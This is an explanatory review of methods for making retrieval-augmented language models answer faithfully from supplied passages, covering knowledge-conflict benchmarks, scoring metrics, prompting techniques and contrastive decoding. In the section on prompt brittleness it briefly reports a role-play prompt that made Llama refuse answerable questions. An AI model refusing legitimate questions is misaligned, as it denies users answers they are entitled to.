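# Improving Faithfulness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation: External Methods and Methods That Read Hidden States

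## Faithfulness to retrieved text and the ways it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer. Companies use RAG so that a model can answer from documents it never saw in training, such as internal records or recent news, and so that readers can check the answer against a text. Both benefits depend on the model using the passages, which language models often fail to do.

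In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), when Ireland gained its independence from England. The passage in the prompt gave the date as 1971, but the model answered 1922, a year that appears nowhere in the passage. The model had learned that date in training and could state it without any passage. Researchers call such knowledge parametric because it is stored in the model's parameters. A knowledge conflict occurs when a passage and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers.

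The model's answer was also true, since most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922 and the passage had been deliberately edited to say 1971. Faithfulness means agreement with the supplied passages, whether or not they are true, so the faithful answer here was 1971. Marking down a true answer is still useful because the false date stands in for a common situation in which the passage is right and the model's memory is stale, such as when a price changed last month or a company rule never appeared on the public web. By editing passages, researchers can create such conflicts and know beforehand which answer comes from which source. This method can't show whether a source is trustworthy, and Lee and colleagues warn that support in a passage does not establish that a claim is correct.

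### How answers go wrong

The failure in the Irish example is answering from memory. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this failure by running the same questions twice, once with unedited passages and once with the answer swapped for another name, date or number. Averaged over six open models, word overlap with the expected answer was 76.0 out of 100 on the unedited passages and 56.9 on the edited ones. Because the questions are the same and the passages nearly identical, the difference is a fairly clean measure of the effect.

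Irrelevant text can also make answers less accurate, even when the right passage is still in the prompt. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, which introduces ProbeRAG, a method for reading conflicts from a model's internal activity, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of irrelevant text with those of conflicting text. For the conflict condition, they replaced key entities in the passage with others of the same type. For the noise condition, they left the passage unchanged and added others that resembled the question but were unrelated to its answer. Qwen3-8B answered 71% of questions correctly with the original passages, 59% with noise and 56% with conflict. The two other open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-v0.3, also got worse in both conditions, and conflict hurt them more than it hurt Qwen.

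When the passage is unaltered, a model can ignore it and still answer correctly from memory, so the 71% reflects both reading and remembering. Swapping the entity removes the help from memory, and some of the 15 points lost were probably due to that help rather than to reading. Gao and colleagues also find that some wrong answers under conflict are incoherent mixtures of passage and memory, which an accuracy figure doesn't separate from other errors. To explain the effect of noise, they suggest that irrelevant text makes the model draw on unrelated knowledge and give it too much weight in the answer. They support this with individual cases, so it is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established finding.

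Long answers bring a different failure, in which the model adds claims that the passages don't support. A summary may follow its source for nine sentences and supply an invented figure in the tenth. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) isolates this tendency with questions about entities that don't exist in the documents, where the only right response is to decline. With 128,000 tokens of documents in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on grounding, meaning roughly that it could find facts that were there, but it still invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about non-existent entities. A remedy that makes a model prefer the passage over its memory may do little for this failure, because the passage may contain nothing on the point and so nothing that conflicts with the model's memory.

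### What happens inside the model

The remedies differ mainly in where they act on the model, so comparing them requires some knowledge of how it works. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

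Each layer makes two additions to a hidden state. The first comes from attention heads, small units that carry information between tokens. For the token at hand, a head gives every token up to that point a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. This is how a date in the passage can reach the place where the model is about to write its answer. The second addition comes from a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token's vector without looking at the others. Several lines of research connect feed-forward layers with the recall of facts learned in training, which is why some methods for suppressing memory go to work there. In outline, leaving out some rescaling:

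new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer the model converts the final token's hidden state into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(t) is the logit of token t, then

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u

A model that writes numbers one digit at a time might have to choose between 1971, the faithful answer, and 1922. The two answers first differ at the third digit. If "2" has a logit of 5 there and "7" has a logit of 4, then "2" is e, or about 2.7, times as likely as "7". The model adds each digit it picks to the text before predicting the next, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its digits' probabilities at each step. A single digit can therefore make the answer unfaithful, because once the model has written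 "192" it can no longer produce 1971.

### Levels of access

Not every user can access a model's token probabilities and internal signals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false or unsupported output, groups these methods by the access they require. Black-box detectors use only generated text, sometimes by comparing several answers. Gray-box detectors also use the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. White-box detectors need hidden states, attention maps or other internal signals.

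That scheme covers detectors, which leave the model unchanged. Methods that retrain a model also need its weights (parameters) and the means to change them. Such a method may never inspect the hidden states that the training program computes. It can score only the output and adjust the weights to make better-scoring output more likely.

Papers use "black box" to mean different things. Gao and colleagues apply it to prompting, decoding rules (rules for choosing tokens) and fine-tuning on preferred answers, because they see all three as working on the model from outside. By the definition in *OpenHalDet*, only prompting would qualify. Many decoding rules adjust logits before the model picks a token, and Lee and colleagues list the need for next-token distributions among the limitations of their own procedure. A customer whose provider returns only text can't use such a rule, and can't fine-tune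 without the weights or a training service from the provider. None of the three involves reading the model's internal representations, so "external method" is a better name for them, with "internal method" for anything that reads or changes hidden states, attention or other activity inside the model.

### The tests and what they measure

The Irish question comes from NQ-Swap, the standard test of knowledge conflict for short answers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, built it from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. They used software to select questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location, then replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with a different entity. The version used in *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) has about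 4,000 items. The method takes little work and leaves no doubt about the expected answer, but it produces some odd passages. The edited text on Ireland still mentions the Irish War of Independence right after the year 1971, and a reader who knows the period would suspect a misprint.

ConFiQA has three parts that vary in difficulty. Its QA part asks questions that need a single fact. Its MR part (multi-hop reasoning) asks questions that chain several facts together, one of them counterfactual, and its MC part (multi-conflicts) does the same with several counterfactuals. FaithEval's counterfactual task is further from simple lookup. One of its passages describes minerals as pivotal in forming fossils, and the question asks whether a rock, a crystal, a mineral or a bone is most likely to form a fossil. The faithful answer is the mineral. Lee and colleagues found that on most FaithEval questions,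 the passage contains the wording of either none of the options or more than one, so matching words is not enough to identify the answer.

Two of these names don't mean the same thing in every paper. SQuAD is a reading test made of questions on Wikipedia passages. Gao and colleagues use a version with factual conflicts written into the passages, whereas Lee and colleagues use the ordinary version to check that a remedy does no harm where the passage and the model's memory agree. A gain on SQuAD is therefore evidence about handling conflict only in Gao and colleagues' paper. *Accept or Repair* uses FaithEval as a multiple-choice test and reports accuracy, while *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports text-overlap scores, so their FaithEval numbers shouldn't be compared directly.

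RAGTruth covers the long answers that the conflict tests leave out. It contains answers that models wrote from retrieved material, with labels for each answer as a whole and for the individual words that lack support. Researchers mostly use it to test detectors. Li and colleagues include it among their 17 datasets, but they have models write new answers and use GPT-4o-mini to label each one as a whole. Their RAGTruth results therefore depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels rather than the original ones, which other papers use.

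The usual scores for short answers are exact match (EM) and F1. EM is the share of answers identical to the reference after minor clean-up such as lowercasing and removing punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. If the reference is "1971" and the model writes "in 1971", EM is 0, P is 1/2, R is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

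Gao and colleagues give both scores for three models with and without the passage, before any remedy. The EM figures, in percent, are these:

| Model | Passage | FaithEval | ConFiQA QA | ConFiQA MR | ConFiQA MC | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 6.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | 53.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
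| Qwen3-8B | yes | 23.8 | 64.2 | 55.1 | 50.2 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | no | 4.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | yes | 37.7 | 44.0 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

Without the passage, the models score close to zero, as expected on tests whose correct answers contradict what the models learned. MR and MC questions both require several facts, but more of those facts are counterfactual in MC. From MR to MC, scores fall by almost 19 points for Llama, 9 for Mistral and about 5 for Qwen. The damage from additional contradictions therefore depends a good deal on the model, and a remedy has more room to improve Llama's score than the others'.

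The measured gap between models also depends on the score used. On FaithEval, Llama leads Qwen by 29 points of EM but by only 11 points of F1 (66.9 against 55.5). Some of the Qwen answers that EM marks wrong probably have the right content but use more or different words than the reference. A method that teaches a model to answer in the test's format would raise EM without making the model more faithful.

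Detectors give each answer a risk score, so they need another measure, the AUROC. This is the chance that a detector scores a random bad answer above a random good one. If a detector gives two bad answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two good answers scores of 0.6 and 0.1, it orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold for flagging answers, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but anyone deploying one still has to choose a threshold. If only one answer in twenty is bad, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms.

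### Error rates of recent models

Frontier models still make these mistakes, at rates that vary greatly with the test. Google's FACTS Grounding test asks for long answers based on a document in the prompt, and automated judges decide whether the document supports them. Google DeepMind (2025) released a second version in December 2025 and kept some of the questions private. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 74.2% on this test, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Grok 4 54.7%. According to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest, GPT-5.2 led the public ranking by March 2026 with 76.17%, which means that almost a quarter of its answers still failed.

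Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the part of the suite that tests parametric knowledge, up from its predecessor's 63.2%. Its grounding score fell by about 5 points, more than the margins of error of roughly 2 points on each score. One pair of models can't establish a pattern, but this pair shows that faithfulness doesn't necessarily improve as models learn more.

Other tests give much lower rates. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, ranks models by having them summarize articles it keeps private. Its detector scores each summary for consistency with the article, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara's researchers have also built FaithJudge, a language model that judges answers using annotated examples in its prompt. Their *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) puts the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%, although the same model failed about 26% of the time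 on FACTS Grounding. The tasks and the judges differ, so neither figure is the model's general error rate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), also from Vectara, reports that both trained detectors and language-model judges still have difficulty identifying hallucinations accurately.

Many open models still struggle with questions that the documents don't answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) tested 35 models on such questions. With 32,000 tokens of context, only 7 models invented answers to fewer than 10% of them, while 17 did so for more than a quarter. These are best-case figures, measured at the sampling temperature (the setting for randomness in choosing tokens) at which each model invented the fewest answers. The best model, GLM 4.5, invented answers to 1.19% of the questions. For most models, the rate rose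 as the documents got longer.

All the models named here have since had successors, and the newest ones may do better. But most experiments that compare remedies use smaller, open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, since outsiders can read a model's hidden states only if its weights are available. Gao and colleagues use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in their main comparison. Li and colleagues mostly use models of 3 to 14 billion, with some experiments at 70 billion. On at least one test, an open model came close to commercial systems. FaithJudge gave Llama-3.3-70B a hallucination rate of 16.44% in 2025, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o and 16.05% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Size alone also made little difference in *Accept or Repair*, where six models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters averaged 67.5 points across edited and ordinary passages without any remedy, and Llama-3.1-70B,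 at least five times the size of any of them, scored 68.9.

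## The case for external methods, and prompt design

The main argument for external methods is that faithfulness is a relation between two texts, the answer and the passage. A reader who has both can see that "1971" agrees with the edited passage on Ireland and that "1922" doesn't, without knowing anything about the model's layers or attention heads. If the text is enough to recognize a faithful answer, a program can check answers by comparing texts, and a training procedure can reward the ones that pass. Someone who rewrites a prompt can run the same check to see whether the new wording works.

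External methods are also easier to reuse with a new model. A prompt or scoring rule written for one model will at least run on its successor, but a classifier that reads one model's hidden states will not work on another, because the other model represents text in different vectors. Prompts are the easiest to transfer, since they need only text input and output. A reward for faithful answers can also be reused, but the training has to be repeated on the new model.

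One objection is that users want more from a faithful model than agreement between texts. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) work entirely with prompts, but they argue that faithfulness should concern how a model extracts its answer, and that a faithful model derives it from the passage instead of guessing from memory. An outside tester can check this by editing the passage and seeing whether the answer changes. This works well for comparing models on a thousand questions but is less practical for a single live answer, which is one reason to look inside the model.

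### Opinion-based prompts and counterfactual demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues start from an observation about people. Someone who hears a factual question can often answer from memory without looking at the text, but to report what another person thinks, they have to read what that person said. An opinion-based prompt therefore presents the passage as the statement of a narrator, whom Zhou and colleagues always call Bob, and asks for Bob's opinion. For the Irish question, with the passage cut to one short sentence, their plain template gives this prompt:

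> In 1971, most of Ireland left the United Kingdom. Q: When did Ireland gain its independence from England? A:

The opinion-based template gives this one:

> Bob said, "In 1971, most of Ireland left the United Kingdom." Q: When did Ireland gain its independence from England in Bob's opinion? A:

A memorized fact is not enough to answer a question about Bob's opinion, since Bob may believe something else. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a passage on the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show names the singer Bosco in place of Lady Gaga. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model with 175 billion parameters, answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain prompt. It gave the same answer when the question ended with "based on the given text" and when an instruction told it to read the information first. It answered "Bosco" when the question asked for Bob's opinion.

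Their other technique uses demonstrations, which are solved examples placed in the prompt before the real question. In a counterfactual demonstration, the passage contains an altered fact and the answer follows the passage. For each test question, a small encoder model converts the question and a pool of these examples into vectors, and the procedure adds the most similar examples, up to 16, to the prompt. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but someone has to build the pool.

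To test both techniques, Zhou and colleagues swapped the answers in Natural Questions passages and kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage. This ensures that there is a memory for the passage to override. They then counted how many responses contained the passage's answer and how many contained the memorized one. These are the results for text-davinci-003, in percent:

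| Prompt | Demonstrations | Contains passage's answer | Contains memorized answer | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 59.0 | 32.1 | 6.2 |
| Opinion | none | 79.4 | 9.8 | 24.9 |
| Opinion and instruction | none | 79.1 | 7.9 | 48.6 |
| Plain | ordinary | 43.3 | 49.4 | 35.1 |
| Plain | counterfactual | 86.9 | 6.5 | 80.2 |
| Opinion and instruction | counterfactual | 90.9 | 2.8 | 85.2 |

Zhou and colleagues combine the two middle columns into a memorization ratio, which is the number of memorized answers divided by the sum of the two columns. It falls from 35.2% in the top row to 3.0% in the bottom row. Counterfactual demonstrations account for most of the drop, since they bring the ratio down to 7.0% even with the plain prompt. Ordinary demonstrations make the model less faithful than no demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the ordinary demonstrations are mainly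 well-known facts, which a model can get right without reading the context.

The counterfactual demonstrations come from the same swapping procedure as the test questions, so they may partly teach the model to expect swapped names. It is unclear how much they would help with an outdated price or a revised company rule. They seem to do little harm on ordinary passages. With the original passages restored, the share of responses containing the right answer stayed between 90.5% and 93.9% in every setting that Zhou and colleagues report.

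Opinion prompts can also help with questions that the documents don't answer. Zhou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on 113 news questions with "I don't know" among the options. On the unanswerable ones, it chose that option 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the opinion-and-instruction prompt, and it got every answerable question right with both. The much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat improved only from 14.3% to 36.7%. Three demonstrations raised this to 91.8%, but its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88.7% to 43.5%, so the demonstrations mostly made it decline more often.

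### Strict instructions

A simpler approach is to tell the model to stick to the passage. Lee and colleagues compare a standard prompt, which tells the model to answer "using the passage", with a strict prompt, which tells it to answer "using only the passage, even if the passage contradicts what you know". Both prompts also request a few words at most, so answer length differs little between them.

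Averaged over six models, the strict wording raised scores on edited passages by 2.2 points (3.4 on NQ-Swap and 1.2 on FaithEval) and left scores on ordinary passages almost unchanged. It used 3% more tokens. It corrected 9.3% of the wrong answers on edited passages and made 3.7% of the right answers on ordinary passages wrong. Sampling a second answer from the standard prompt made 2.7% of them wrong, so the strict wording did little extra harm.

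Lee and colleagues' gain of 2.2 points is small compared with Zhou and colleagues' results, but the two studies have different starting points. Zhou and colleagues' plain prompt doesn't mention the passage, whereas Lee and colleagues' standard prompt already tells the model to use it. Lee and colleagues also use newer models and keep questions for which the model has no memorized answer that competes with the passage. Under these conditions, there are fewer errors for an added instruction to correct.

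### Role play and fact-level comparison

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, compare opinion prompts with two more elaborate methods. One is KRE, which uses role play to change how a model decides when passage and memory conflict. (The same name also covers a collection of test questions, including the version of SQuAD with conflicts written into its passages.) The other is their own method, FaithfulRAG, which has the model write down what it remembers before it answers. It works in three stages:

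1. The model lists the knowledge that the question calls for, writes a short text on it from memory, and breaks that text into single facts.
2. The system cuts the passage into chunks, turns the facts and the chunks into vectors, and selects the chunks most similar to the facts.
3. The model drafts an answer from the selected chunks and judges whether they are reliable and sufficient. If they aren't, it adds material from the full passage and reasons step by step to a new answer.

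The selection stage finds chunks on the same subject as the model's memory, whether or not they agree with it. If the model's memory is "Ireland became independent in 1922", this stage would probably retrieve the sentence that contains 1971. Detecting the contradiction depends on the model's reasoning in the last stage.

On Llama-3.1-8B, FaithfulRAG raised accuracy from 63.3% to 79.8% on FaithEval and from 69.5% to 86.3% on SQuAD with conflicts. Opinion prompting reached 68.1% and 73.4% on the same two tests. On unedited SQuAD passages, FaithfulRAG scored 96.6%, slightly above the plain prompt's 95.2%.

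Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the last stage, average accuracy over four tests fell from 81.9% to 59.8%, below the plain prompt's average of 67.0%. Step-by-step reasoning alone reached only 64.8%, and they suggest this is because a model that reasons about a conflicting passage becomes less likely to rely on it. Removing either the list of needed knowledge or the text written from memory lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. They never removed both together, so the gain may come mostly from selecting and rereading relevant chunks, with the comparison against memory adding little.

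### How brittle prompts are

In *Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the first version of their ProbeRAG paper, Gao, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue that prompt methods are highly sensitive to instruction design and may not carry over to other domains or tasks. Their results seem to support this. On Llama-3.1-8B, opinion prompting raises F1 on ConFiQA's multi-conflict questions from 28.0 to 67.4 but lowers EM on FaithEval from 53.1 to 15.1.

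*FaithfulRAG*, however, reports that the same kind of prompt improves the same model's FaithEval score by 4.8 points. The paper counts any response that contains the reference answer as correct. Suppose a model replies to the Irish question with "In Bob's opinion, Ireland gained independence in 1971." The reply is faithful and contains the expected answer, but its EM is 0 and its F1 is 0.22, because only one of its eight words is in the reference.

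Zhou and colleagues' table shows that format can change EM substantially, and that EM can rise even as faithfulness falls. Adding an instruction to the opinion prompt nearly doubled EM, from 24.9 to 48.6, but barely changed the share of responses containing the passage's answer. With ordinary demonstrations, EM rose from 6.2 to 35.1 even though the model answered from memory more often.

Gao and colleagues used each prompt method's original template and capped responses at 128 tokens. The opinion template doesn't ask for a short answer. Methods that retrain the model used ConFiQA examples, so the model probably learned the expected answer style as well as the habit of following the passage. Most of the 38-point drop on FaithEval therefore probably comes from extra words rather than lost faithfulness. The two teams may have laid out the questions differently, so subtracting one result from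 the other won't show exactly how much of the drop comes from extra words. Format may also explain part of the ConFiQA gain, since in Zhou and colleagues' runs the opinion prompt made exact matches more common.

Marking a reply correct whenever it contains the expected answer has the opposite weakness, because a reply that gives 1971 and then states that the true year is 1922 would pass. With that caveat, opinion prompting has a small and fairly steady effect in *FaithfulRAG*. Across three models and four tests, the change ranges from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 7.9, and 11 of the 12 changes are gains.

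The other two methods raise the same question. These are Gao and colleagues' EM scores for Mistral-7B-v0.3, in percent:

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA QA | ConFiQA MR | ConFiQA MC | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.7 | 44.0 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| KRE | 36.5 | 72.8 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 33.9 |
| FaithfulRAG | 40.3 | 63.5 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 40.1 |

Both methods gain 20 points or more on most of ConFiQA and almost nothing elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a Mistral 7B model, FaithfulRAG gained 19.8 points on FaithEval and 18.5 on SQuAD with conflicts, compared with 2.6 on each here. The stricter score probably explains some of the difference, and the 128-token cap may have cut off some step-by-step answers. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause, since three researchers worked on both papers.

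Some of the brittleness is real, though. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, KRE raised Mistral's accuracy on FaithEval from 61.9% to 73.2% but lowered Llama's from 63.3% to 51.6%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, it cut Llama's accuracy from 84% to 38.3% with unedited passages, because the model refused to answer. A refusal is wrong under any scoring method when the passage contains the answer. Prompts therefore need testing on each model, even though they can run on all of them.

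Zhang and colleagues also found that prompts can replace one kind of error with another. They sorted Llama's wrong answers on MuSiQue with conflicts by comparing each with the answer the model gave without the passage. Opinion prompting reduced errors that repeated the memorized answer from 13.6% of questions to 8.1%, but errors in which the model picked the wrong item from the passage rose from 5.2% to 7.8%, which cancelled almost half of the benefit.

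Zhou and colleagues tested four OpenAI models of up to 175 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were generally better at giving up a memorized answer when the passage contradicted it. But across all questions, including those a model couldn't answer from memory, the larger models had higher memorization ratios because they had memorized more answers.

The newer evidence is thin and covers only strict prompts. Lee and colleagues' strict prompt raised the combined score for edited and ordinary passages by 1.1 points on average across their six main models, by 1.9 for Qwen3-32B and by 4.5 for Llama-3.1-70B. On Llama-3.1-70B, it beat all seven contrastive decoding baselines. But it lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score by 0.6 points. On the six models' short answers, the gain was 1.7 points when scored by word overlap, but only 0.5 and 1.2 when scored by two language-model judges that accept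 paraphrases. None of these four papers tests prompts on a current commercial model.

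## Decoding constraints: contrasting answers with and without the passage

Unlike prompting, which changes only what a model reads, contrastive decoding changes how it picks tokens. At each step the model scores the possible next tokens under two different prompts, and a formula combines the scores. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), the version that most later work builds on. CAD runs the model once with the passage and the question and once with the question alone, including the answer so far both times. Without the passage the model can only draw on memory, so CAD uses those scores as an estimate of parametric knowledge and subtracts a share of them.

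### The CAD formula

CAD gives token t the score

score(t) = (1 + α) × z_with(t) − α × z_without(t)

where z_with(t) is the token's logit with the passage in the prompt, z_without(t) is its logit without the passage, and α is a strength that the user sets. At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which turns the subtraction into a division. A logit differs from the logarithm of the token's probability only by a number that is the same for every token, and this number cancels when softmax makes the results sum to 1. CAD therefore picks tokens in proportion to

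weight(t) = p_with(t) × [p_with(t) / p_without(t)]^α

The ratio in brackets is the factor by which the passage raised or lowered the token's probability. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between token and passage. If the passage doesn't change any token's probability, every ratio is 1 and CAD has no effect at any value of α. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

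Two examples with invented probabilities show what the ratio does. The first is the Irish question, with each year treated as a single token. The second follows a real case in *Accept or Repair*, in which a passage says the University of Connecticut women's basketball team owns "the two longest winning streaks" and gives the longest as 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3-8B answered "111" with ordinary decoding and "two" with CAD.

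| Token | With passage | Without passage | Ratio | Weight at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 (faithful) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 1922 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 111 (faithful) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| two | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.89 |

On the Irish question, ordinary decoding favors "1922", and CAD puts "1971" ahead. On the basketball question, ordinary decoding already gives the right answer, "111", but CAD changes it to "two". CAD lowers the weight of "111" because the model already gave it a high probability without the passage. The passage multiplies the probability of "two" by 20, just as it does for "1971", and nothing else in the formula distinguishes the helpful case from the harmful one.

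A weaker contrast would have given the right answer to both questions. With these numbers, 1971 overtakes 1922 once α exceeds about 0.09, and "two" doesn't overtake "111" until α exceeds 0.40. But a user has to set one α for thousands of questions, and the range that works for one question may not overlap with the range that works for another.

Very small probabilities also cause trouble. If the passage raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.01, the ratio is 1,000, and at α = 1 the token's weight is 10. A token whose probability the passage leaves unchanged has a weight of at most 1. This may explain an example in *AdaCAD*. When asked how many steps the CN Tower has, Llama-3-70B with CAD didn't give a number of steps and instead wrote that a man named in the passage had climbed the stairs in 7 minutes and 52 seconds.

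### The loss on ordinary passages

Shi and colleagues' results showed little of this harm. For LLaMA-30B, CAD raised EM from 9.6 to 37.7 on NQ-Swap and from 23.8 to 34.0 on the unedited passages. Only two FLAN-T5 models lost points on the unedited passages, and the larger one fell from 85.5 to 82.5. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's earlier training on Natural Questions.

Later evidence suggests that the effect depends more generally on how well the model already uses the passage. LLaMA-30B answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly even with the correct passage in the prompt, so pushing it toward the text could only help. FLAN-T5 already read well, so the same push could turn many right answers into wrong ones. Newer models are closer to FLAN-T5 in this respect, and contrastive decoding lowers their accuracy too.

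Wang and colleagues measured the loss in *AdaCAD*. They had Llama-3-70B answer 500 questions from memory, then edited each passage to agree with the model's answer. On these passages, greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) scored 88.2% and CAD at α = 1 scored 64.0%. On NQ-Swap, where the passages contradict the model's memory, CAD raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6%.

In theory, the ratios should stay near 1 when there is no conflict. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the ranking of the 20 most likely tokens before and after the adjustment. The rank correlation was 0.56 with conflict and 0.57 without, so CAD reordered the candidates about as much in both cases. A passage presumably shifts the odds of many names and phrasings besides the answer, and CAD amplifies all of these shifts.

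Lee and colleagues found that on ordinary passages, 83.6% of the answers from plain sampling occur word for word in the passage. CAD changed 18.5% of these, and 41% of the changes produced an answer that the passage doesn't contain. CAD lowered F1 by 3.0 points where the model gave its answer a probability below 1% without the passage, and by 7.4 points where that probability was 50% or more. CAD thus does the most damage when the passage agrees with what the model already knows, which is when the answer is most likely to be right.

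### Adjusting the strength

AdaCAD sets α afresh for every token, according to how far the two distributions differ. Its measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is the distribution with the passage, q the distribution without it, and m their average, then

JSD = ½ × sum of p(t) log₂[p(t)/m(t)] + ½ × sum of q(t) log₂[q(t)/m(t)]

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no tokens. In the invented examples, if all the remaining probability is on one other token, the divergence is about 0.19 for the Irish question and 0.09 for the basketball one. With these values as the contrast strengths, 1971 scores 0.70 against 0.50 for 1922, and "111" scores 0.69 against 0.26 for "two", so AdaCAD chooses the right answer in both cases.

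The measured results are more mixed. On Llama-3-70B, AdaCAD cut the loss on questions without conflict from 24 points to 2, but kept only 11 of the 28 points that CAD gained on NQ-Swap. Wang and colleagues report an average lead of 14.2 points over CAD across four models and six question sets. Much of that lead comes from running CAD at α = 1 throughout, a setting that suits conflicts. When they used Llama-3-8B and tuned CAD's α separately for each of the five sets with unedited passages, AdaCAD's average lead on those sets shrank from 19.3 points to 3.4. Greedy decoding averaged 62.9% on the same five sets and AdaCAD 62.6%, so for this model AdaCAD's whole improvement over greedy decoding came from NQ-Swap.

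For long answers, the evidence for CAD depends on the baseline. Shi and colleagues found that CAD raised an automatic factuality score for LLaMA-30B's news summaries from 76.8 to 87.8, but their baseline picked tokens at random in proportion to probability. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding as their baseline, which they found better than such sampling on one of the news sets. Against this baseline, CAD slightly lowered the factuality of Llama-3-70B's summaries on both news sets. On meeting summaries limited to a given topic, CAD raised the score from 76.7 to 83.9, and AdaCAD reached 85.1. In longer text the two distributions differ little at the start, so AdaCAD keeps α at 0.3 or above there.

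*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents COIECD, which uses a threshold to decide how to apply the contrast to each token. The text a model generates usually stays within a narrow band of entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over tokens. COIECD treats a token outside this band as a sign of conflict. For such tokens, it adds the contrast, α × [log p_with − log p_without], to the log probability with the passage, as CAD does. For all other tokens, it adds the same contrast to the log probability without the passage.

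The choice of α changes how COIECD works. At α = 1, its rule for unflagged tokens reduces to log p_with, which is ordinary decoding, so COIECD contrasts only the tokens it flags. At α = 2, the rule reduces to 2 log p_with − log p_without, which is CAD at strength 1. Lee and colleagues tuned both methods and chose α = 2 for COIECD and α = 1 for CAD, which probably explains why the two score within 0.3 points of each other on all five of their main tests. At α = 0.5, the rule averages the log probabilities with and without the passage, which gives memory equal weight, and scores on edited passages fell by 22.8 points.

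### Switching the contrast off

A formula that always adjusts the scores can always overturn a right answer. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, therefore replace the sliding adjustment with a choice among three ways to pick each token:

1. If the divergence between the two distributions is at most 0.3, and the top token without the passage leads the next one by at least 0.30 in probability, No-Worse CAD uses the distribution without the passage.
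2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, it uses the distribution with the passage.
3. If neither condition holds, it uses a contrastive method.

The last step uses CoCoA by default, which combines the divergence with measures of the model's certainty (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025). Under greedy decoding, No-Worse CAD reproduces the model's closed-book answer exactly whenever step 1 applies to every token.

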